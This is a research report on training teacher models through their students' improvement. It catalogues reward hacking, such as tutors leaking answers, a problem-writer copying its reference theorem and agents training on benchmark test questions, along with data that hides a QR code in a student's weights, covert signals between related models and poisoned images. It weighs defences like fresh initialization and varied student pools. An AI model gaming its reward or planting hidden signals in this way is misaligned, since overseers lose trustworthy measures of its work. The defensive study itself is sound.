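# Varied and freshly initialized students as a defense against teachers that game their reward

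## How a teacher is rewarded through its students, and how it can cheat

Some machine learning research trains one model, the teacher, to teach another, the student. The teacher produces practice problems, training texts, or one side of a tutoring conversation. The student learns from this material and then takes a test. The student-improvement reward is the student's score after teaching minus its score without teaching. Reinforcement learning, a family of methods that make a model more likely to repeat whatever earned it reward, then adjusts the teacher to increase this reward.

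Rewarding a teacher through its students is appealing because nobody has to define good teaching in advance. The lack of a definition is also a weakness, because each update reinforces whatever preceded a high score, whether that was a lesson that would help any student or one that worked only because of a quirk in the student that received it. "Cheating" here means earning a high reward without teaching well, whether or not the teacher intends to.

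Rewarding a teacher for its student's progress predates chatbots. In *Learning to Teach* (Fan, Tian and colleagues, 2018), a small teacher network decided, batch by batch, which training examples an image classifier kept. The teacher earned more reward the sooner the classifier reached a set accuracy on held-out data. After training with a simple network on handwritten digits, the teacher could select colour photographs for a student with a different architecture, and that student did well on roughly half the data. So a teacher can learn something that also applies to students other than its first. *Reinforcement Teaching* (2022) tied the reward to the student's relative improvement and let the teacher choose practice tasks or adjust the size of the student's learning steps. In *Self-Adapting Language Models* (2025), a single language model writes its own training data and earns reward for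 how well it performs after training on them. The paper notes that a separate teacher could write the data instead.

### One round of training

In symbols, the teacher produces output D, a learning procedure A turns a student into the taught student A(D), and a test Φ returns a score. Training the teacher means searching for the one that maximizes the expected value of Φ(A(D)). *Synthetic Data for any Differentiable Target* (Thrush, Park and colleagues, 2026) writes the objective in this form. Subtracting the untaught student's score does not change which teacher is best, provided the teacher has no influence on that score. The value is an expected one because the teacher samples its output at random and the designer may also pick the student at random, which is the only way variety among students can affect the reward.

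SOAR, the system that Sundaram, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Models to Teach Themselves*, built, shows what a round looks like in practice. Teacher and student start as two copies of the same small language model, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct. The teacher writes several sets of 64 maths problems with answers. For each set, a copy of the student trains for 10 short updates and then attempts 64 problems from a collection so hard that the original model failed every one of them 128 times out of 128. The copy's accuracy minus the untrained student's accuracy is the reward for the whole set, averaged over several parallel trainings because any single one is noisy. The teacher's update makes the better-paid sets more likely. Then the student goes back to its saved weights and the next round begins, for up to 200 rounds. (There is one exception: when recent rewards pass a threshold, the best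 trained student becomes the new starting point.)

The teacher never sees the hard problems and gets only a number as feedback, but this is enough for it to learn to write useful problems. Given 32 tries per problem, students trained on both the teacher's problems and the hard ones solved 9.3 percentage points more of the unseen hard MATH problems than students trained on the hard ones alone. Only about a third of the teacher's problems came with a fully correct solution, so material that looks bad can teach well. The reverse is presumably true too, which makes it harder to catch cheating by reading the teacher's output.

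A full round takes a lot of work to produce one number, so some schemes reward the teacher based on an estimate instead. Thrush and colleagues calculate, for each training example, how the final score would change if that example counted slightly more. *CompassPlay* (2026) compares the direction in which a new problem would push the student's weights with the direction in which a set of reference problems would push them, and rewards the teacher for agreement between the two. Either way, the teacher can now also exploit any gap between the estimated and actual improvement.

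### Students that train and students that only read

The procedure A takes two forms. In SOAR, it changes the student's weights. Elsewhere, the weights are frozen, and the student "learns" by having the teacher's text in its context while it takes the test.

Tutoring systems mostly take the second route. In *From Problem-Solving to Teaching Problem-Solving* (Dinucu-Jianu, Macina and colleagues, 2025), a tutor and a frozen student discuss a maths problem for up to 16 turns, and the student then attempts the same problem with the conversation still in view. *SHERPA* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) also tests the student on the tutored problem, and its reward is the student's accuracy with the tutoring history minus its accuracy without it. *The Assistance Dilemma* (Macina, Kapur and Sachan, 2026) uses a stricter test. The student attempts an unseen variant of the problem, and a placeholder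 replaces everything the tutor wrote, so only the student's own notes remain.

The choice of route determines which cheats are possible and which defenses are available. A frozen student has the same weights in every round, and the designer cannot give it new random ones because a language model with random weights cannot process text meaningfully. The designer can only swap in another model, change its instructions, or vary how it samples its replies. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues and Macina and colleagues all trained their tutors against the same student, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, and Macina and colleagues warn that this risks fitting the tutor to that model's particular failure modes. One advantage of a frozen student is that the teacher cannot plant anything in its weights, since nothing the teacher writes outlasts the conversation.

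When a student learns by updating its weights, the teacher can plant patterns in those weights. Thrush and colleagues trained a generator to paraphrase Wikipedia articles so that a model trained on the ordinary-looking text ended up with a scannable QR code in its weights. A teacher can fit its output to the student's optimizer, learning rate, data order and starting weights.

### Splitting the score

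It helps to split the score that teacher T earns on student s into parts:

score(T, s) = g(T) + h(T, s) + c(T)

This report introduces the notation for bookkeeping, and none of the works cited uses it. The term g is teaching value, the gain that any student would get. The term h is the gain specific to student s, defined to average zero over the intended population, meaning all the students the teacher should be good for. The term c is the gain from shared exploits, which raise every student's score without real teaching.

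Suppose the intended population has 100 students, and a trick adds 20 points to one student's score and nothing to the other 99. The population average rises by 0.2 points, and this increase is part of c. For the vulnerable student h is +19.8, and for each of the others it is −0.2. A teacher that meets the vulnerable student in every round gets 20 points for the trick, while one that meets a random student gets 0.2 on average, so its incentive is a hundred times smaller. If the trick is instead to hand over the test answers, and this adds 20 points to every student's score, drawing students at random doesn't reduce the incentive, because the teacher gets 20 points with any student.

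Varying the students can remove h from the expected reward, but not c. If the designer draws students at random from the intended population after the teacher has committed to its output, h averages to zero and the expected reward is g + c. If the draw comes from a narrower pool, the expected reward also includes the average of h over that pool, which need not be zero. A pool of 50 students that all descend from one model may be not much better for this purpose than a single student.

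The term h can include honest teaching, such as a lesson pitched at one student's level that does little for the rest. A teacher that works out what each new student needs and supplies it raises the average, so that skill belongs to g. No number of student scores can separate g from c, because both raise every student's score. Telling them apart takes a different test or a look at what the teacher did.

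### Four cheats

**Data keyed to the starting weights.** *Dataset distillation* compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images by directly optimising their pixels. *Dataset Distillation* (2018) produced 100 such images for one particular network, using that network's initial weights in the optimisation. Training on them raised the network's accuracy from 8.82% to 54.03% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes. When the images were instead optimised to work with randomly drawn starting weights, 100 of them brought networks to 36.79% on average. The 17-point gap shows how much there is to gain from knowing the student's weights in advance, and a gain of that sort is part of h. The gap does not measure how much worse the first set would do on a new network, because the two results come from different sets of images.

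**Data can be keyed to the student's architecture or training recipe.** The recipe includes the optimizer, learning rate, number of steps and data order. The same distillation work has a small example. It trains the student on a fixed schedule of ten steps, with one image per class at each step, and runs through the schedule three times. The images for the early steps tend to look noisier than the later ones, so each image is apparently suited to its place in the schedule. An architectural version might exploit the way one model's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into units, splits up long numbers. This too is h, but new starting weights don't prevent it if the architecture and recipe stay the same.

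**Some signals work only between related models.** Two models with a common ancestor share internal structure that an unrelated model lacks. Subliminal learning, in which a student acquires a teacher's trait from data with no visible connection to that trait, is a documented case. When the teacher's reward comes to depend on a signal that only the pair can read or use, the two are colluding, again with no intent required. Shared ancestry is common. SOAR's teacher and student begin as the same model, and in the coding experiments of *CompassPlay* one set of weights plays both roles throughout. The gain is part of h, because unrelated students do not share it. But if every student in the pool is a relative, h has the same sign for all of them, and drawing students at random will not cancel it.

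**Leaked answers.** This cheat, which is c in the formula, has the most evidence behind it. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues measured what happens when a tutor is rewarded only for the student's solve rate. Training raised the share of conversations in which the tutor gave away the solution from 29.3% to 89.5%, while the student's improvement, which the reward tracks, rose from 11.3 to 36.2 points. *ClinTutor-R1* (2025) reports the same cheat in medical teaching. A tutor whose reward stressed whether a group of students reached the right diagnosis learned to announce the diagnosis early. Teaching a group didn't prevent this, as the formula predicts. Xu and colleagues deliberately vary their students but still need a separate check that blocks any message containing the final answer.

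A teacher can also keep leaking solutions when doing so no longer raises its reward. Under the stricter test of Macina and colleagues, which removes the benefit of leaking, a tutor trained without explicit penalties still leaked in 61% of conversations, compared with 31% with the penalties. The student gained about the same either way. These results come from a single training run per condition with a small tutor, so the exact figures deserve little weight. But the mechanism is plausible, because reinforcement learning does not discourage a habit that leaves the reward unchanged.

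Other shared exploits are less like giving the student the answer. In the theorem-proving experiments of *CompassPlay*, the problem-writer could see the reference theorem used to score its new problems, and by the 75th iteration 96% of the eligible problems were near copies of it. A copy pushes any student's weights in almost the same direction as the original, so copying would have been rewarded just as well with a more varied set of students. In *PostTrainBench*, Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents ten hours to improve a small language model on a chosen benchmark, and some of the agents trained the model on the benchmark's test questions. *PostTrainBench* evaluated those agents but did not update them on their scores. A teacher in a reward loop with the same access could take the same shortcut, and the reward would push it to get better at doing so.

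### Three measures

The first defence is to give the student new weights in each round. A reset returns the student to one fixed set of saved weights, while fresh initialization draws new random weights that the teacher cannot know in advance. Only fresh initialization is meant to stop the teacher from tailoring data to the starting weights. With resets, the student starts from the same weights every time, so over 200 rounds the teacher has many chances to find out what data works on them. Published descriptions do not keep the two methods separate. For instance, Sundaram and colleagues call their students "fresh", but these students start from the original pretrained model, which makes them resets.

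A varied pool targets the rest of h. The designer draws each round's students from several architectures, training recipes and model families, so a trick fitted to one of them earns reward only when that one is drawn. This should work against data keyed to an architecture or a recipe, and against signals between related models, but only in the ways the pool actually varies.

The designer can keep some types of student away from the teacher during training and test it on them afterwards, which leaves the reward unchanged. What counts as a new type is debatable. Xu and colleagues hold out three of their seven student types, but all seven run on the same underlying model and differ in the style of instruction they accept. The test measures the transfer gap, which is the gain of students like those in training minus the gain of the held-out types. In the notation above, g and c appear in both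 gains and cancel, leaving the average h of the training types minus the average h of the held-out types. A teacher that has learned to exploit its training students should therefore show a large gap, but one that reads out the answers to every student may show none.

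## Starting each round with new students

When a round ends, the designer can keep training the same student, reset it to a checkpoint (a saved copy of its weights), or replace it with a randomly initialized network. Each option has been used in published systems, and the choice determines what a teacher can learn about its student from one round to the next.

### Keeping, resetting and redrawing

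Keeping the same student takes less compute than starting each round with a new one. In *CompassPlay*, the student keeps training from round to round, and the reward for a new problem depends on the student's current weights. A 200-round run of *CompassPlay* took 95 GPU-hours on average, while a reimplementation of SOAR, which trains copies of the student and then discards them, took 109 GPU-hours for 20 rounds. *GASP* (2026), a method for training models on coding problems they write themselves, also cites this repeated training as a drawback of SOAR.

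A trick that depends on a student's exact weights may stop working after a while if the student keeps changing. But the teacher's own output causes some of that change, and anything it trains into the student in round 10 is still there in round 11. A private code can therefore grow from almost nothing. For example, a phrase in the teacher's output may happen to push the student in the rewarded direction. The student learns to respond to the phrase, the phrase earns more reward, and the teacher uses it more often.

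A reset stops this on the student's side, because the student carries nothing over from earlier rounds. But each update changes the teacher permanently, and the student restarts from exactly the same saved weights. In SOAR, the teacher writes four sets of problems per round and four copies of the student train on each set, which makes 16 trainings a round and 3,200 in a full run, all from a handful of starting points. Averaging over the four copies makes the reward less noisy but does nothing about h, because the copies start with identical weights and differ only through randomness in training. If anything, a less noisy reward makes it easier for the teacher to learn a quirk of the saved weights.

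With fresh initialization, the teacher can learn how the designer draws the weights, but not which weights will come up next. To see exactly what this removes, let a stand for the student's architecture and training recipe and θ for its starting weights, and split the student-specific gain in two:

h(T, s) = h_type(T, a) + h_start(T, a, θ)

Here h_type is the average of h over random starts, and h_start is the remainder, which averages to zero over random draws of θ. If every round begins from the same saved weights θ₀, the teacher's expected reward is g + c + h_type + h_start(T, a, θ₀), and the teacher is fully rewarded for any trick that works on θ₀. If every round begins from a new draw, h_start drops out and the expected reward is g + c + h_type.

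Code meant to give each student new random weights can easily fail to do so. If a script sets the same random seed before training each student, every student starts with the same weights, just as if one student were being reset. If a designer generates ten random networks once and then rotates through them, a trick that works on one of them will work again every tenth round. The script must also draw the weights after the teacher has committed to its output, or at least keep them hidden from the teacher.

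### A QR code in a student that was reset every time

The QR code that Thrush and colleagues hid in a model's weights is the best evidence that resetting the student leaves the teacher's target fixed. The teacher was a small Llama model, and the student was GPT-2, an early language model that is tiny by current standards. The target was a 21-by-21 patch of weights in the corner of GPT-2's last matrix, which turns the network's internal state into a score for each possible next token. Each weight counted as one colour if it rose during training and the other if it fell, so the teacher had to steer 441 weights up or down using only paraphrases of Wikipedia articles.

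In each of 200 rounds, the teacher wrote 98,304 paraphrases and GPT-2 trained on them for 96 steps. According to the paper's description of the algorithm, the student resets after every call, so each round started with the original GPT-2. The teacher succeeded despite these resets. By the end, one more training run from the original weights produced a code that a phone could scan.

People who read the data can catch some tricks of this kind but will miss others. In a smaller version of the experiment, where the target was a 6-by-7 picture of the number 67, the sample texts late in training were still coherent paraphrases with some factual errors, and they would not have alarmed a reader. When the goal was instead to shrink the overall size of the same matrix, the sampled text decayed into strings of unrelated words.

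These results should worry someone building a loop like SOAR somewhat less than they might seem to, because this teacher had unusually good feedback. It got a separate reward for every paraphrase, calculated by differentiating through GPT-2's whole training run, while SOAR's teacher gets one reward for 64 problems. Thrush and colleagues also tried rewarding their teacher with only the target score, on a task where it had to discover a particular 32-character string, and it never learned any part of the string. The QR code came from a single run, and the picture of 67 came out perfect only on a second attempt with different articles. The experiment shows that ordinary-looking data can have a very precise effect on one set of weights, but not that a teacher rewarded with test scores would find such data in a few hundred rounds.

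The paper doesn't test whether the same paraphrases would draw the code in another network. All the experiments with patterns in the weights used the same published GPT-2 checkpoint, and the validation runs for the 67 picture changed the articles but not the student.

Thrush and colleagues tested one other starting point, for a different goal. They trained teachers to make Llama 3.2 Instruct better at predicting text in German, Spanish, French or Italian. The teachers weren't told the goal but learned to write in those languages, and their data also worked on Llama 3.2 Base. The Spanish data lowered perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) on Spanish text from 163 to 20 for Base and from 204 to 31 for Instruct. But Spanish text teaches Spanish to almost any language model, and these two models are closely related. It is therefore unsurprising that g carried over, and the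 result is weak evidence about the QR code.

I guess that the code would not transfer to a GPT-2 pretrained from different random weights, because each weight in the patch links one vocabulary entry to one internal coordinate of the network, and those coordinates mean different things in separately trained networks. Training a second GPT-2 from scratch would show whether this is right.

### Lessons for a known start and for any start

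*Dataset Distillation* (2018) came closer to the missing comparison, using small image classifiers as students. Its "teacher" is the procedure that adjusts the pixels of the training images, and it can exploit a student more thoroughly than a model that has to write text can.

When the starting weights θ₀ are known, the procedure begins with random images x̃ and a learning rate η, and repeats three steps:

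1. Train the network on the synthetic images for one step, which gives new weights θ₁ = θ₀ − η∇ℓ(x̃, θ₀), where ℓ is the network's error.
2. Measure the error of θ₁ on real images.
3. Work backwards through the training step to find how each pixel affected that error, and adjust the pixels and η to reduce it.

When the starting weights are unknown, the procedure uses fresh initialization, drawing 4 to 16 new sets of random starting weights at every repetition. A separate network trains from each set on the same synthetic images, and the procedure adjusts the pixels to reduce the sum of the networks' errors. The final test used 200 networks whose starting weights had not been used to make the images.

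Training images work much better when they are made for a network whose starting weights are known. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, ten images, one per digit, raised one known network's accuracy from 12.9% to 93.8%. With 100 images the known network reached 96.6%, while 100 images made for random starts brought unseen networks to 79.5% on average. The table repeats the CIFAR-10 result for comparison and adds three experiments in which networks already trained on one collection of digits had to adapt to another. All figures are percentages of test images classified correctly after training on 100 images, and the ± gives the standard deviation.

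| Task | Images made for one known start | Images made for random starts, unseen networks | Randomly chosen real images, unseen networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, from random weights | 96.6 | 79.5 ± 8.1 | 68.6 ± 9.8 |
| CIFAR-10, from random weights | 54.0 | 36.8 ± 1.2 | 21.3 ± 1.5 |
| Pretrained on MNIST, adapting to USPS | 97.9 | 95.4 ± 1.8 | 94.9 ± 0.8 |
| Pretrained on USPS, adapting to MNIST | 93.2 | 92.7 ± 1.4 | 87.1 ± 2.9 |
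| Pretrained on SVHN, adapting to MNIST | 96.2 | 85.2 ± 4.7 | 84.6 ± 2.1 |

Giving up knowledge of the start costs about 17 points on MNIST, as it did on CIFAR-10. What remains is still better than random real images by 11 points on MNIST and 15 on CIFAR-10, so a procedure that can't exploit any particular start still finds something useful to teach. (On MNIST the margin is thinner than it looks, since simply averaging the real images of each digit gave 77.1%.)

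The pretrained networks are the closest comparison here to language models, and their results are mixed. Without access to the network's exact weights, the procedure lost half a point when adapting from USPS to MNIST. When adapting from SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, it lost 11 points, nearly all of its advantage on that task, and did no better than random real images.

The images changed too. Those made for a known start often look like random noise, which the paper attributes to their encoding the particular starting weights along with the training data. Those made for random starts contain recognizable digits and objects, including a fairly clear ship. But a designer can't always tell from the teacher's output whether it was aimed at one student. The paraphrases in the QR code example served one set of weights and still read like paraphrases. One difference is that the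 paraphrasing teacher began as a model that writes normal text, while nothing pushed the images to look like anything recognizable.

Random starts also don't ensure that what students learn is benign. The same procedure can produce harmful images if the designer optimizes for harm. A few poisoned images, optimized against 2,000 well-trained classifiers, caused 200 classifiers outside that set to mistake one category for another after a single training step. Variety among the targets made the attack general. Someone who uses a flawed test of fresh students to reward a teacher should likewise expect the teacher to find a trick that works on students in general.

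### Why one lesson cannot suit every start

*Dataset Distillation* also includes a small piece of algebra that explains why teaching unknown students is so much harder. Take a student that multiplies each of D input numbers by a weight and adds up the results. Its weights form a list θ of length D. Suppose one particular list, θ*, fits the real data best. The teacher supplies M examples, with inputs forming the rows of a matrix X and the correct answers forming a list y. After one step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the student's weights are

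θ₁ = θ₀ − (η/M) Xᵀ(Xθ₀ − y)

Collecting the terms that contain the start gives

θ₁ = (I − (η/M) XᵀX) θ₀ + (η/M) Xᵀy

where I is the identity matrix, which leaves a list of numbers unchanged. We want θ₁ to equal θ* whatever θ₀ was. The second term doesn't involve θ₀, so the first term has to vanish for every possible start, and that requires (η/M) XᵀX = I. The identity matrix has rank D, meaning that it acts on D independent directions. XᵀX comes from M examples and can't have a rank above M. Hence M ≥ D: the teacher needs at least as many examples as the input has dimensions. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, so a student of this kind would need 784 examples.

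If the teacher knows the student's starting weights, one example is enough, however large D is. Suppose the student has two weights, the right values are (2, 0), and the student starts at (0, 0). The teacher gives it a single example with input (1, 0) and answer 2, with η set to 1. The student predicts 0, is off by 2, and reaches (2, 0) in one step. If a student that starts at (0, 5) gets the same example, it also predicts 0 and moves to (2, 5), which corrects the first weight but leaves the second unchanged. Adding a second example, with input (0, 1) and answer 0, corrects the second weight too. With η set to 2, because the step averages over two examples, the pair takes a student with any starting weights to (2, 0).

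Repeating the one-example lesson doesn't help the second student. Plain gradient descent on a linear model only moves the weights along the training inputs, so the second weight never changes. Neural networks are not linear, and in the image experiments, spreading the lesson over several steps helped a great deal.

Resetting to the same student each round gives any teacher, not just a strange or malicious one, an incentive to tailor its lessons to that student. A lesson for a known student only has to contain the difference between where that student is and where it should be, which takes much less material than overwriting whatever an arbitrary student started with. A teacher limited to 64 problems and a student that trains for ten steps is short of material, so the student-specific lesson is the better choice.

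With fewer than D examples, no lesson in this model suits every start, so h_start will not be zero for each student, even with fresh initialization. Some students will do better than others, as in the MNIST result, where the same 100 images gave networks of the same design accuracies with a standard deviation of 8 points. Fresh initialization removes the reward for aiming at a particular start, because the teacher can't tell which one it will get. The scores remain uneven and their average falls, so a drop in reward after switching from resets to fresh students doesn't necessarily mean that the designer has broken something.

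No small training set can suit every possible starting network, so *Dataset Distillation* uses starting networks that behave alike, such as those drawn by one standard initialization method or pretrained on the same data. This makes the teacher's job feasible but weakens the defence, because the teacher can again target whatever those networks all have in common.

### How often to replace the student

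Training a new student every round is practical when the students are small classifiers. When a student takes long to train, the designer may prefer to keep it for several rounds before replacing it. The best evidence on how to do this comes from research on emergent communication, in which two networks have to invent a code. The speaker sees an object and sends a message, and the listener uses the message to pick out the object. The speaker resembles a teacher and the listener a student, but both earn reward when the listener guesses correctly, whether or not the listener has improved. The two networks can succeed with a code that only they understand, so the game is useful for studying private codes.

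In Li and Bowling's (2019) *Ease-of-Teaching and Language Structure from Emergent Communication*, a speaker described one of 32 objects (eight colours, four shapes) in a two-letter message, and a listener tried to pick it out from five objects. In one condition the speaker kept the same listener for 300,000 training iterations. In the other it got a listener with new random weights every 6,000 iterations, 50 listeners in all. Li and Bowling call this a "reset", which is fresh initialization in this report's terms.

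Both speakers ended up with a success rate of about 97%, so the reward didn't distinguish them. But when Li and Bowling froze the speakers and gave each one 30 new listeners, the listeners learned faster from the speaker that had met many listeners. The code of the speaker with a single listener had become harder to teach as training went on. Li and Bowling also measured how regular the codes were by checking whether similar objects get similar messages, on a scale where a perfectly regular code scores 1. The score rose to 0.59 during training when listeners were replaced and fell to 0.51 when they weren't. They ran each condition 1,000 times, so the difference is real, but it isn't huge, and the typical code was still far from regular after fifty replacements.

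The next experiment gave the speaker ten listeners of different ages instead of one, and replaced one of them every 600 iterations. This avoided the sudden collapse in success each time a new listener arrived, but it also lost most of the benefit of replacing listeners. The structure score stayed around 0.56, about the same as with ten listeners and no replacement. Replacing all ten at once brought it back to 0.59.

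The training curves suggest why. When a new listener replaces a lone one, success falls to 20%, the rate expected from guessing, so the speaker has a strong reason to try other messages. When one listener in ten is new, success falls only to about 82%, because the other nine still understand the old code. Li and Bowling found that the speaker's messages became more varied after an abrupt replacement and hardly changed after a gradual one. The benefit also depended on how much the speaker explored. When they halved its bonus for varied messages, they no longer saw much effect from new listeners.

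The arithmetic is similar for a student-improvement reward. If the reward is averaged over ten students and nine of them carry over, a private code that works on those nine keeps about nine tenths of its reward. A smooth reward curve during replacement therefore suggests that the replacement is doing little to disrupt such codes. This argument comes from a toy game with tiny networks, so I wouldn't rely on the exact intervals. The point about abruptness seems likely to hold more widely, since it follows from the averaging.

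Rita, Pietquin and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Communication*, took replacement to its limit and started a new listener after every single update of the speaker. They also worked out what a kept listener does to the speaker's objective. The loss that both networks try to reduce splits exactly into two parts:

loss = information loss + co-adaptation loss

The information loss measures how ambiguous the messages are, and would remain even with an ideal listener. The co-adaptation loss measures how far the actual listener is from that ideal. A speaker can reduce the co-adaptation loss by adapting its code to what this particular listener understands. Rita and colleagues found that when speaker and listener train together throughout, as is usual, they consistently overfit the co-adaptation loss and develop a code that works for the training objects but fails on new ones. When the researchers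 controlled this overfitting, the codes became more regular and generalized better.

In Rita and colleagues' analysis, the pressure to suit a particular student weakens as that student gets closer to the ideal, so the starting weights of a barely trained student strongly affect the reward. Training a student for too long brings back overfitting to the training objects. They therefore tested a version in which each new student trains until its results on separate validation data stop improving. SOAR instead trains its students for only ten steps at first to save computation, which probably makes the saved weights matter more.

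The paper also describes a check that doesn't require replacing anything during training. The designer freezes both networks, trains a new listener from scratch on the speaker's messages, and compares its loss with the old listener's. This takes too much compute to do at every update, but a designer who keeps one student for a long time can do it occasionally.

### SOAR's promotions

SOAR changes its starting point for a purpose other than defence. When the teacher's average reward over three rounds exceeds 0.01, a gain of one percentage point, Sundaram and colleagues take the best set of problems from that round and the four students that trained on it. The student with the median score becomes the new baseline, and later rounds start from its weights. They call this a promotion, and no run had more than four in 200 rounds.

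In the plotted run, the reward rises until the first promotion at about round 27, drops, fluctuates for about 50 rounds, and rises again until the second promotion at about round 86. Honest teaching would be expected to produce this drop, because the promoted student has already learned from the problems that helped the old one and so gains less from them. Teachers trained without promotions wrote less useful problems, so promotions help build a curriculum.

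Promoting the student offers little protection against student-specific exploits. The new baseline is the old one plus 10 to 20 steps of training on the teacher's own problems, so it presumably keeps most quirks of the original weights. Anything the teacher planted in the promoted student also stays for all later rounds, whereas a strict reset would remove it. The teacher also gains some influence over the baseline score that the designer subtracts, so in principle it could leave a weakness in the student and earn reward by repairing it after the promotion. SOAR doesn't directly encourage this, because it rewards each set of problems only for the gain in its own round, but a scheme that credited the teacher with gains over many rounds would.

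Sundaram and colleagues checked whether their gains depended on one student's training history. On the hard MATH problems, with 32 tries per problem, promoted students beat students trained on the hard problems alone by 8.5 percentage points. New students trained on the accumulated problems beat the same baseline by slightly more, so the benefit comes from the problems rather than from a lucky training run. But the new students were again copies of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, the model the teacher had been rewarded on throughout, so the check doesn't show how much of the gain is specific to that model.

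### Options for language models

A language model with random weights can't understand text, so strictly fresh initialization would mean pretraining a new model for every student in every round. That is too expensive except in experiments with very small models. The substitutes for full reinitialization differ in how much of the student they change.

The method that takes the least compute is to draw new random weights for a small part of the student. Many fine-tuning methods leave the main model unchanged and train a small added module, which can start with different weights each time. This should prevent tricks that depend on the module's starting weights. The rest of the student stays fixed, including nearly everything a teacher might exploit.

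A designer can also make variants of one checkpoint by adding random noise to its weights, or by training each copy briefly on different text before the teacher's lesson begins. This takes little compute and changes the whole network. How much variation is needed is an open question. With too little, a message like the QR code might still get through, while too much would damage the student's ability to process text. Rerunning the experiment of Thrush and colleagues with a slightly different GPT-2 in each round would be a good way to find out, and using the small picture of 67 would keep the compute manageable. Even if the method works, the variants will still share whatever they inherited from the original checkpoint.

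Separately pretrained models are the closest substitute for fresh weights. *Dataset Distillation* set the precedent with pretrained classifiers, but it had 2,000 networks to draw from, while someone working with language models might have five or ten. A teacher that trains for hundreds of rounds will encounter each of them many times, so the students are fixed targets again, although exploiting any one of them earns a smaller reward. Separate pretraining also matters because some hidden signals pass only between models of common origin.

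With so few models, it may be better to use them one after another than to mix them from the beginning. The teacher trains against one checkpoint for a while, and then the designer switches to a model the teacher has not trained against, replacing every student at the same time, as Li and Bowling's results support. The switch also helps measure how much of the teacher's success depended on the old student. Each student gets the same amount of training before its test, so if the average gain falls from 10 points to 4 at the switch, up to 6 of those points were specific to the old student. The true number may be lower, since the new model may already know what the teacher was teaching or may need lessons at another level. If the gain recovers only after many more rounds of training the teacher, much of what the teacher had learned was specific to the old student.

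## Choosing which students go into the pool

Fresh initialization leaves h_type, the gain specific to a student's architecture and training recipe, and the designer can reduce it only by varying the kinds of student in the pool. If students of type a come up with probability p_a, the teacher's expected reward is

g + c + Σ p_a h_type(T, a)

where the sum runs over all types in the pool. Take a trick that adds 20 points on one architecture and nothing on the others. If the designer draws that architecture nine times out of ten, the trick earns 18 points on average. With four architectures and equal chances, it earns 5.

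An even draw therefore looks best, but a small pool has a second weakness. A teacher that writes 64 problems per round can fit several tricks into them. If it finds one for each of the four architectures and the tricks don't interfere, it gets 20 points whichever student is drawn. Adding more architectures makes this harder. So does varying a setting such as the learning rate, which has too many possible values for the teacher to prepare a separate trick for each.

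Students can differ in random seed, architecture, size, pretraining data, training recipe and stage of training. Most measurements come from small image classifiers and game-playing agents, so they are better evidence about which differences matter than about how much protection a pool of language models would give.

### Seeds

A new seed gives a student new starting weights and usually a new data order. This takes almost no extra compute, but a teacher can still exploit anything else about the student, such as its architecture. *Improve Cross-Architecture Generalization on Dataset Distillation* (Zhou, Zhong and Chen, 2024) gives an example in the baseline it tries to improve. The baseline uses gradient matching, which adjusts a few synthetic images until a network's weight updates on them resemble its updates on real images. The procedure restarts many times with new random weights, so it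 already includes fresh initialization. After 1,000 iterations with 10 images per class of CIFAR-10, networks with the architecture used to make the images reached 44.6% accuracy when trained on them. ResNet18, a deeper standard network, reached only 15.6%, compared with 10% for guessing.

ResNet18 would learn poorly from any 100 images, so tailoring doesn't explain the whole gap. But *Towards Mitigating Architecture Overfitting on Distilled Datasets* (Zhong and Liu, 2023) found that gaps between architectures are wider after training on distilled images than on selected real ones. The gaps also grow as the networks differ more in depth and in how their layers connect.

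For language models, a new seed changes much more if it applies from the start of pretraining than if it affects only the fine-tuning. Two models labeled with different seeds may still share their starting weights.

### Which architectural differences matter

Varying the students' architectures should make data tailored to one network's structure ineffective. Some structural changes matter far more than others, as Zhao, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Boosting the Cross-Architecture Generalization of Dataset Distillation through an Empirical Study* (2023). They used 100 synthetic CIFAR-10 images made by a method called MTT, which drew on many training runs of a single architecture, a three-layer convolutional network. MTT designed the images so that training on them would follow the same path as training on real data. Zhao and colleagues then trained altered versions of the network on these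 images. The figures are percentages of test images classified correctly.

| Student's difference from the original network | After the 100 synthetic images | After all of CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.5 | 86.6 |
| Twice as wide | 64.8 | 88.3 |
| One extra layer | 59.0 | 87.2 |
| Batch instead of instance normalization | 47.3 | 88.5 |
| ResNet18 with instance normalization | 44.7 | 92.4 |
| ResNet18 with batch normalization | 42.3 | 93.7 |

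Normalization layers rescale the signals inside a network, either image by image (instance) or over a whole batch. Swapping one kind for the other improves the network slightly when it trains on all the real data, but lowers its score by 16 points when it trains on the synthetic images. Doubling the network's width doesn't lower the score. A pool of networks that differ only in width would therefore look varied but do little to discourage tricks of this kind.

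The method that scored highest on the original network also lost the most when the normalization layer changed. Zhao and colleagues compared MTT with two other methods, DSA and DM. On the original network, MTT scored 63.5%, DSA 51.7% and DM 49.5%. With the other normalization layer, the scores fell to 47.3%, 43.3% and 46.2%, so MTT's lead over DM shrank from 14 points to 1. MTT kept a lead of 8 points on VGG11, another standard network, when it had the original kind of normalization. Someone who ranked these methods as teachers by their reward on one student would have picked the right one but badly overestimated its advantage.

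The problem is smaller when the teacher has more material. When the normalization layer was changed, MTT's images lost 16 points with a set of 100 images and 9 points with a set of 500. This fits the earlier algebra, in which a teacher gains most from tailoring its lesson to a known student when it has little material.

### Generative Teaching Networks

*Generative Teaching Networks* (Such, Rawal and colleagues, 2019) describes an early scheme that changed the student's architecture every round. The teacher is a network that turns random noise and a class label into a training image. In each round, the designer's script picks a new student architecture and gives it new random weights. The student trains on the generated images for a few dozen steps (32 in the experiments on handwritten digits) and is then tested on real images. The procedure differentiates through the student's whole training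 to work out how to improve the teacher.

The learners varied less than this description suggests. For CIFAR-10, they all had five convolutional layers and differed in width, meaning the number of filters per layer. Judging by the results of Zhao and colleagues, width was probably the least useful thing to vary.

The images still worked on architectures that the generator had not been trained with. To find a quick way of telling good network designs from bad ones, Such and colleagues took designs from a much larger space, built from 11 possible operations, and trained each for 128 steps on generated images. They then compared the resulting ranking with the ranking after 100 passes through the real data. The rank correlation was 0.36 over all designs and 0.56 among the half that did best on the generated images. Using this quick test to choose among 800 random designs, they found a network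 with an error of 3.84%. A search that used real data found one with an error of 3.88% and took 15 times as much computation.

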